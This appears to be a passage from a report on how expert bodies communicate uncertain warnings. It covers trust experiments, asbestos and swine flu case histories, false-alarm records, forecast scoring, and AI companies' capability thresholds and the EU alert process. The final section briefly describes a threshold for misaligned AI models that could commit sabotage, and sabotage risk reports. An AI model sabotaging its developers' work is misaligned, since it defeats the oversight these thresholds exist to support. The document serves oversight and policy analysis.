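| How uncertain they thought the number was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
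| Trust in its source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

A numerical range barely reduced readers' trust in the source, while a vague caveat noticeably reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the source. Ranges also slightly reduced trust in the number, but that is no argument against using them, because it is reasonable to trust an uncertain number a little less. In one experiment that used migration figures, a subject on which British opinion is divided, people's views on immigration did not affect how they responded to the uncertainty. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not make readers see the number as more uncertain.

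The researchers then ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw the rate given as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought it less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues reported similar results from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding the range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

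A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, compared estimates of current deaths with forecasts for the following week. The forecasts are closer to what a panel gives when it issues a warning. The forecast of 591 deaths a day came with a wide range, from 371 to 1,081, but this did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source.

The findings are not entirely consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted scientists less after reading a forecast of COVID-19 deaths that included a range. All these experiments measured trust immediately, before anyone knew whether the figures were right. A panel that gives a single number may lose much more trust later if the number proves wrong, as British ministers did over BSE. The experiments also dealt with statistics such as unemployment and deaths, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings of a disaster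 that has never happened.

### Unlikely outcomes that would do great damage

Probability words work worst for rare catastrophes. "Remote chance" on the British yardstick covers both 4% and 0.004%, although the expected loss from the same event is a thousand times greater at 4%. The American scale goes no lower than 1%. A panel worried about such an unlikely event needs to give a number, even if only to the nearest factor of ten.

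Negative wording can make a serious chance sound negligible. Kent noted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" invites readers to dismiss it. By his reckoning, an estimate that Cuba was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American spy plane would have meant about a 25% chance that it would try. Budescu found that readers asked for a number overestimate "unlikely" events, but this may not contradict Kent, because people who write down 33% may still feel that an "unlikely" event needs no preparation. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend stating the chances of both outcomes, such as a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving.

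They also encourage IPCC authors to describe the extremes of a range, because an improbable outcome can matter greatly if it is large or irreversible. The IPCC has changed its practice since 2007, when it left faster ice flow out of its main range for sea-level rise. Its 2021 report discussed "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, including some whose probability is poorly known. It gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 in a scenario with very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" because scientists had a poor understanding of how ice sheets behave.

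Saying that an outcome "cannot be ruled out" is much better than omitting it, since a planner choosing a power station's site then has a figure to test the design against. But the phrase gives no odds, and people can say it of almost anything. Kent reserved the bare word "possible" for such cases and hoped it would prompt readers to make contingency plans. He warned that this would fail if analysts dulled readers with many trivial possibilities.

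A panel can often say more by assessing a cause and its effect separately, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise when one depends on the other. In the bird flu example, the panel may be unsure whether the virus will spread between people but very sure that hospitals could not cope if it did. A single rating of "low confidence" would hide the second judgment.

The probability, the possible damage and the main caveat should stay together. Officials who repeated the BSE working party's "most unlikely" left out the warning that went with it. Kent's office once had to draw up tables showing how another country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office overprinted the tables in red with an instruction not to use them without the full cautions, in case someone separated them from the text. A panel today could achieve much the same by putting the probability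 and the possible damage in one sentence, since people tend to quote whole sentences.

### When "no evidence" sounds like "no danger"

On 14 January 2020, WHO posted on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" that the new coronavirus was spreading between people. At a briefing the same day, a WHO official said that limited spread between people was certainly possible. Both statements were accurate, but many readers saw only the first and could easily have taken it as reassurance. On 20 January, China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

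How much reassurance a search provides depends on its chance of finding the harm. If the probability of a harm was *p* before the search, and the search would have found a real harm with probability *s*, then the probability after finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*).

Suppose the probability that a technology is harmful is 5%. If a study that would detect a real harm 80% of the time finds none, the probability falls to about 1%. If a study that would detect it only 10% of the time finds none, the probability falls to 4.5%. If nobody has looked, it stays at 5%. An official could truthfully report "no evidence of harm" in all three cases.

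Small trials are particularly weak evidence about rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one user in 10,000, about 97% of trials with 300 users will have no such injuries. If 20 million people then take the drug, it will seriously injure about 2,000 of them.

A panel can keep readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for proof of safety by describing how researchers looked for harm. Instead of "there is no evidence that the drug is harmful", it could write, "A trial of 300 people found no serious injuries. It would probably have missed any injury that affects fewer than one person in 1,000." If nobody has done a suitable study, the panel should say so. Similarly, when tests find no dangerous ability in an AI model, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to find one.

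### The objection that numbers are falsely precise

The British government tells its analysts to use words because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. An experienced analyst writing in The Cipher Brief argues that the American scale should have four categories instead of seven, because nobody can forecast human behaviour to the nearest five percentage points. The objection to precise figures is stronger for a new technology, because there may be no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

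One reply is that a probability can express how strongly experts believe something, not only how often it happens. A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs to know how strong that belief is. Experts who use words instead of numbers still have to make this judgement. The British yardstick defines "likely" as about 55% to 75%, so an analyst who writes the word is making a numerical claim, but only readers who know the definition can see it.

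Budescu and colleagues recommend matching the precision of a statement to the precision of the evidence. A range such as "between 1% and 20%" gives readers numbers but is clearly not an exact measurement. Governments can also compare it with their own thresholds for acting, which they cannot do with the word "unlikely".

Precise forecasts can contain information that the broad categories on official scales lose. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues examined 888,328 forecasts of world events from a forecasting tournament and found that rounding them to a few such categories consistently reduced their accuracy. However, most of the questions concerned familiar kinds of events that would soon have a definite answer, such as elections and conflicts. Experts judging an unprecedented catastrophe are unlikely to be as precise.

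Numbers also let other people check a panel's record, which they cannot do with a warning that markets are "vulnerable". If a panel gives each of 40 unrelated dangers a 5% chance, about two of them should occur, provided no one acts to prevent them. If ten occur, the panel has underestimated the risks.

Sometimes the experts' estimates differ so widely that even a range would be misleading. A panel can then follow Kent's advice and call the outcome possible, without a modifier. It should also describe how the harm would happen and name the observations that would let it give odds.

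## False alarms, missed hazards and ignored warnings: the record

Nobody has kept a full list of expert warnings, so the share that proved right is unknown. The best-known attempt to learn from past cases is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013.

### How the agency chose its cases

The first volume contains 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos, radiation and CFCs. The editors picked well-known hazards that were understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. They asked each author when the first credible warning came, what regators did about it, what this cost, and what others could learn. Most of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had helped discover the ozone hole. They knew their subjects well but were unlikely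 to be neutral about whether the warnings deserved more attention.

In all 14 cases the hazard was real, although governments had at first considered it harmless. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but found none they thought suitable. For the second volume, the European Environment Agency consulted several expert groups on topics, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health specialists. The agency added a chapter on false alarms and others on current disputes, such as whether mobile phones cause brain tumours.

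The delays were long in the cases the editors chose, but the editors started mainly from known disasters. The volumes can therefore show how delays arise, but not how often warnings are right or how often governments ignore them.

| Hazard | Early warning | Later action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898: a British inspector reports harm to workers' lungs | 1998: Britain decides to ban all asbestos | 100 years |
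| Lead in petrol | 1925: experts at a US hearing warn of health effects | 1970s: countries begin to phase it out | About 50 years |
| PCBs, chemicals used in electrical equipment | 1937: a researcher reports liver damage in rats, after deaths among workers | 1972: Sweden bans uses that release them into the environment | 35 years |
| Mercury in Minamata Bay, Japan | 1956: investigators link a new disease to a factory's waste | 1968: the factory stops using the process responsible | 12 years |

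### A century of warnings about asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Their findings appeared in annual reports that politicians and officials received, but nobody refuted or acted on them.

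In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people from one workroom. Murray added that factories now took more trouble to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked whether the other nine workers had died.

The factory inspectorate considered asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, however, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers had good reason to accept weaker evidence than the inspectorate did, because they would have had to pay the claims.

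The first health study of asbestos workers, published in 1930, found scarred lungs in a quarter of 363 workers, and in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. The true figures were probably higher, since the study left out anyone who had already quit because of illness. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought just two prosecutions by 1968.

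In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Of these patients, 45 had been in contact with asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause, but new British dust limits in 1969 still took no account of cancer.

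One reason for the delay applies to any slow-acting hazard. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after a person breathes the dust, and factories kept getting cleaner. A company could always say that its current workers breathed much less dust than those who were now ill, and it would take decades to show whether the new level was safe. Workers also pointed to the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party, a group that excluded colleagues who had died of asbestos disease.

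The Dutch government expected 52,600 asbestos victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. According to a study for Greenpeace, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 could have spared about 34,000 of them.

Counting a 100-year delay from Deane's 1898 report to Britain's asbestos ban relies partly on hindsight. Her report stands out now because she was right, but at the time asbestos was one of four dusty trades that had come to the inspectors' attention. A fairer count starts in 1964, when most experts agreed that asbestos caused mesothelioma, and still gives a delay of 34 years before Britain banned it.

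### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms, which the first volume lacked. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most of these cases came from a few works by critics of regulation.

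They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% to 95% on their scale) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international panels, then at national reviews, and then at individual studies. If the reviews disagreed, they usually did not accept the case as a false alarm.

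| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics had evidently used the term loosely, since the 28 real risks include global warming and damage to the ozone layer. The four false alarms all happened in the United States. In 1977 the government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a process that does not occur in humans. In 1971 the agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. The Food and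 Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation for many years. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. Hansen and Tickner think more research could not have prevented any of these mistakes.

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but the share of false alarms is 12.5% (4 out of 32) if we count only the cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false alarms. Their definition also leaves out false alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. For example, the claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism led many British parents not to vaccinate their children, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the share would rise to 15 out of 43, or 35%. This is an overestimate, because one of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

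Some of the 32 undecided cases may also be false alarms, because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. WHO's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They class the link between BSE and human disease as undecided, although British ministers had called it probable in 1996.

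The larger problem is how cases got onto the list. A book about over-regulation is unlikely to include an alarm that officials quietly dropped after a few months, or a correct warning that everyone accepted. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. But they are comparing a list compiled largely by critics of regulation with a set of disasters chosen by the agency's editors. Neither is a fair sample of warnings, so the comparison cannot show which mistake is more common.

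### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill with influenza, and one died after an overnight march. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four of them, including the dead man, had caught swine flu. Investigators eventually identified 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been infected. They found no sign of the virus spreading between people anywhere outside the camp.

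*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) explains why this small outbreak worried experts so much. Nobody had reported this kind of flu spreading between people on such a scale since the 1920s, so hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies against it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that such a change always led to a pandemic. They also believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

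Two theories made a new pandemic seem due. One was that pandemics came every 11 years, based on those of 1946, 1957 and 1968. The other was that old strains returned once enough people had been born without immunity to them. The researchers who proposed the second theory had expected a swine-type virus between about 1985 and 1991.

Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, which takes months, so officials had to decide in March whether to order vaccine for the following winter. When CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March, one member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of it. By some accounts, CDC's director, David Sencer, and a few members decided during a break that distributing the vaccine once that sign came would take too long. Sencer recommended buying 200 million doses and vaccinating everyone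 before the next flu season. President Gerald Ford, who later said "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution", consulted leading experts on 24 March. They unanimously supported Sencer's plan, and Ford then announced the programme.

The decision was reasonable under the cost-loss rule. Ford asked Congress for $135 million, while the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had prevented all the harm from a similar pandemic, the programme would have been worthwhile if the chance of one was above about 2% for a pandemic like 1957's, or 3.5% for one like 1968's. No vaccine works that well, which raises the threshold, but a repeat of 1918 would have been far worse than either, which lowers it. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, even in hindsight.

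The pandemic never came. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. The programme still went ahead, and vaccination started on 1 October after delays over children's doses and liability for vaccine injuries. By mid-December, CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, including six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, but fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, 40 million people would have 200 to 400 cases if vaccinated and fewer than 40 if not.

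Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. It had cost federal, state and local agencies more than $124 million, and over 4,100 lawsuits probably cost the federal government another $100 million.

Neustadt, a political scientist, and Fineberg, a doctor, studied the programme at the request of the next health secretary. They blamed, among other things, overconfidence in theories based on little evidence and a "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". In March, officials only had to order the vaccine. They could have waited until late summer to decide whether to use it. By then, they would have known whether swine flu had spread during the southern hemisphere's winter. Waiting had its own risk, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks. But officials could have prepared clinics and delivered the doses before making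 the final decision.

Neustadt and Fineberg also criticised officials for not preparing to reconsider. Congress's auditors recommended setting dates in advance for a formal review. Sencer replied that officials had in effect reviewed the programme three times. However, they had not said beforehand what evidence would make them stop. In a 1986 book, Neustadt and the historian Ernest May advised officials to ask what new evidence, by what date, would make them change course.

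### Whether people stop listening

Doctors, journalists and politicians remembered the swine flu programme as a fiasco. According to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg, the programme damaged the credibility of public health. Neustadt and Fineberg had thought the effect on the general public was small, but noted that nobody had good information about it.

Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that false alarms make people ignore later ones. In 1984 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which volunteers who expected an electric shock that never came showed less fear when threatened again. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn reported an experiment in which people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes warned of ice needlessly. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led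 to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of ice helped more.

Tornado warnings offer a test outside the laboratory, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

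These results do not mean that forecasters should simply warn less. Simmons and Sutter found that earlier warnings saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, so a stricter threshold could lead to as many deaths as it prevented. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how forecasters later adopted a stricter threshold, which made them more likely to miss a tornado. Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms.

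Surveys have produced mixed results on whether false alarms change how people respond to warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms responded differently to warnings, even though their impressions of how often warnings were false did not match their county's record. False alarms are unlikely to have changed people's behaviour if they did not notice them, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter.

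The study of tornado casualties is the strongest evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths by making people ignore later warnings, but it may not apply to scientific panels. People in some counties receive tornado warnings every year, always about the same danger, whereas a panel may warn only once every few years, about a different danger each time. A panel's credibility probably depends less on the share of its warnings that prove false than on whether one false alarm was as costly and conspicuous as the swine flu programme.

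### Why sound warnings go unheeded

Officials ignored Deane's warnings about asbestos, and false alarms cannot explain why, since nobody had raised one about asbestos. Her reports reached many people, but none of them had to reply. The warning about PCBs was also neglected. In 1937 the researcher Cecil Drinker presented his results to manufacturers and health officials and then published them, but they did not gain wider attention among policymakers.

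John Snow, a London doctor, had more success in 1854 because he asked for something specific. During a cholera outbreak, he found that nearly all of the 83 people who had died in one area had drunk from the same pump. On 7 September he recommended disabling it, and the authorities removed the handle the next day. Most medical experts rejected his theory that dirty water spread cholera, but the authorities did not have to settle that question to take an inexpensive precaution that they could easily reverse. The outbreak was already declining, so it is unclear how many lives removing the handle saved.

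A warning that recommends no action is easier to ignore, as the economists who warned of a financial crisis before 2008 found. Even when a body recommends action, others may warn officials that the remedy would do harm. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, argued against a complete ban on asbestos because the material saved lives in fires. The journal underestimated the deaths from asbestos and gave little evidence that the material had no substitute.

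Sometimes a warning about a substance and a warning about banning it are both right. In the 1970s, American scientists found that nitrites in cured meat could form chemicals that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978, regulators lowered the permitted amount instead of banning nitrites, and required manufacturers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the harmful reaction.

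Companies have often resisted warnings that threatened their profits. The directors of Turner Brothers, the asbestos company whose workers Doll had studied, tried to stop him from publishing. In the late 1960s Monsanto publicly denied that the PCBs it made were highly toxic. In an internal plan in 1969, the company admitted that contamination was widespread but rejected ending production, because profits would stop and it would be admitting guilt.

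But a company's opposition does not prove that a warning is right, and interests can also lead people to support a warning. In the swine flu affair, Neustadt and Fineberg found that some health officials' own agendas made them more certain that a vaccination programme was needed.

### How a body could score its own warnings

A body that wants to know how well it warns has to keep a record of every hazard it assesses, including those it decides not to warn about. Each entry needs a probability, a deadline and a description of what would count as the harm occurring. The body could then measure its performance as the US weather service does. Trainor and colleagues list the service's measures, which include the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of, the false alarm ratio, and how much notice people received.

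For probabilities, forecasters often use the Brier score:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability given to hazard *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose three panels each assess 20 hazards, one of which is real. A precaution against each hazard costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 100. Governments take it whenever a panel's probability is above 2%.

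| Panel's estimates | Brier score | Total cost of precautions and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every hazard | 0.050 | 100 |
| 5% for every hazard | 0.048 | 40 |
| 40% for the real hazard, 1% for the others | 0.018 | 2 |

The panel that saw no danger and the panel that gave every hazard a 5% chance get nearly the same Brier score, although the first panel's failure to warn led to far greater losses. A body that warns of rare disasters should therefore also estimate the losses its mistakes caused.

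When governments act on a warning and no harm follows, the body that issued it cannot tell whether to enter 0 or 1. Leaving these cases out would make the body's score look worse than it should, because governments are more likely to act on the most convincing warnings, and mostly weaker ones would remain.

Expert bodies can partly solve this by scoring predictions that the response is unlikely to affect. In March 1976, CDC could have recorded a probability that swine flu would spread between people in the southern hemisphere by August. Vaccinating Americans from October could not have changed the outcome, which officials would have known before the first injection. For a slow hazard, a panel could predict what a particular measurement or experiment will show. This tests the reasoning behind a warning, but not the estimate of how much harm would follow.

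Even with a complete record, it may take decades to tell whether a panel's estimates were accurate. If a panel correctly gives each of 20 unrelated hazards a 10% chance, there is a 12% chance that none of them will happen. Critics could then point to 20 warnings and no disasters, even though every estimate was right.

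## Triggers for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities

AI companies try to detect dangerous abilities in a model before anyone uses it to cause harm. They give each new model tasks from fields such as hacking and biology, and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, a report or a halt. A company that sets its thresholds in advance states what evidence would make it change its plans, which the officials running the 1976 swine flu programme never did.

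### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds.

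| Threshold | What would cross it |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that can replace the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A widely trusted model that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much likelier |
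| Automated research | Models that can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress |

"Misaligned" means pursuing goals that the developers did not intend.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to particular tests. It had decided that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The company can now use better tests as they appear, but outsiders cannot tell beforehand which result would count as crossing a threshold.

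The companies' frameworks differ widely on hacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026. OpenAI has two levels. A model is "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. Google DeepMind has a single threshold, which a model crosses if its help with major attacks would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic described the danger in an earlier version of its framework without setting a threshold, and then dropped the category.

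OpenAI bases its threshold on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on how much harm would follow. A model that can automate attacks could therefore be "High" by OpenAI's definition but fall below Google DeepMind's threshold if a company lets only vetted security firms use it.

### Why reporting should come before halting

A report costs a company far less than a halt, so by the cost-loss rule it should report on weaker evidence than it needs for a halt. It also needs time to prepare, so the gap between the two thresholds has to be wider the faster AI improves. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and takes three months to build new safeguards. To have them ready in time, it must act when a model is still nine months short of the dangerous level. If the relevant ability doubles every seven months, the reporting threshold should be at about 41% of that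 level. If it doubles every four months, the threshold should be at about 21%, and if it doubles every two months, about 4%.

Anthropic's first policy included a buffer of this kind, set at sixfold in training scale. The company later admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and in 2024 it replaced the figure with a more general requirement. It thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had an "alert threshold" meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests.

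Doubt about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can also trigger a warning. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research that applied at the time, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

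Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models did. It promises to delay development in only two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and the delay would last until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

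Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

Another reason to keep the two thresholds apart is that staff have a strong incentive to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it forces their company to stop work. They have less reason to bias their judgement if the only immediate consequence is a report. However, a company that never has to stop could report one crossing after another and carry on as before.

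### A threshold met on expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under its policy, the threshold is met when the company can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

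*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the announcement came about. Anthropic had told investors in a stock market filing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it explained that it had based this statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

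Outside evidence pointed the same way. On 5 November, the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is close to what the threshold describes, but the threshold concerns AI's abilities as a whole, not only well-specified tasks, and compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research.

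Counting expectations makes sense for a danger that grows this quickly. At 81-fold growth a year, a company that spent three months confirming the acceleration would see a threefold increase during that time. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and outsiders have seen little of the evidence in this case. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

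The policy requires Anthropic to arrange an external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. If the company crosses the threshold because of what it expects from future models, there may not yet be a model that has crossed it, so on a literal reading the announcement did not trigger this requirement.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop either. However, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep pace with development.

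### Comparing thresholds by expected harm

Companies could compare their thresholds more easily if they expressed them in the same unit. For deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm per year. For each type of attack they calculate

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm per success. If an attack has several stages and all of them must work, *P* is the product of the probabilities for each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. They calculate the expected harm with and without the AI model, and add up the differences over all types of attack.

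Suppose criminals try to break into small hospitals' networks and lock the patient records until someone pays.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then locking the records | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm a year | $20 million | $45 million |

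The model adds $25 million a year. With 1.5 times as many attempts and 1.5 times the success rate, the total is 2.25 times as large, although the model has not made any single attack worse.

The next step is to multiply the added harm by a factor for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's own servers has a factor of 1. Access for vetted customers might have a factor of 0.2, which reduces the added harm to $5 million. Letting anyone download the model might have a factor of 3, because users could then remove its safeguards, and this raises the added harm to $75 million. With a common threshold of $20 million, the company could give the model to vetted customers but would need stronger safeguards before a public release.

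The result depends on the estimates. If there were half as many attempts, both with and without the model, the model would add $12.5 million and fall below the threshold. Real estimates are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. Anterola and colleagues start from a worldwide cybercrime cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The success probabilities and release multipliers are illustrative guesses, which Anterola and colleagues would like to replace with expert elicitation, incident records and audited tests. For now, the method's main use is to show which assumptions two companies disagree about.

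Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons but set no threshold, because they found the evidence too thin to support one. The FBI received almost 860,000 complaints about cybercrime in 2024, whereas very few people have ever attempted a large biological attack. Suppose experts could say only that attempts occur between once a century and once a year, that between 0.1% and 10% succeed, and that a successful attack kills between 1,000 and 10 million people. Under the formula, the expected harm would range from one death a century to a million deaths a year, so any threshold within that range would be arbitrary.

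For automated research, they would measure the pace of AI progress, estimate its normal trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They do not use expected harm here because automated research could make many different dangers worse. They found that a threshold based on the trend could already cover the wording all three companies use.

### The EU panel's qualified alert

Companies apply their own thresholds to their own models, whereas the EU's scientific panel on AI lets outsiders issue warnings. The European Commission's text of Article 90 allows the panel to send a qualified alert about a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It also allows an alert when the panel suspects that a model meets the legal conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the company. The law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations,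 so an alert on this ground does not require evidence of danger.

The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. It may then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model, or move towards requiring safeguards or withdrawing the model from the market. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to give reasons, unlike the "act or explain" rule for the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations.

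The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

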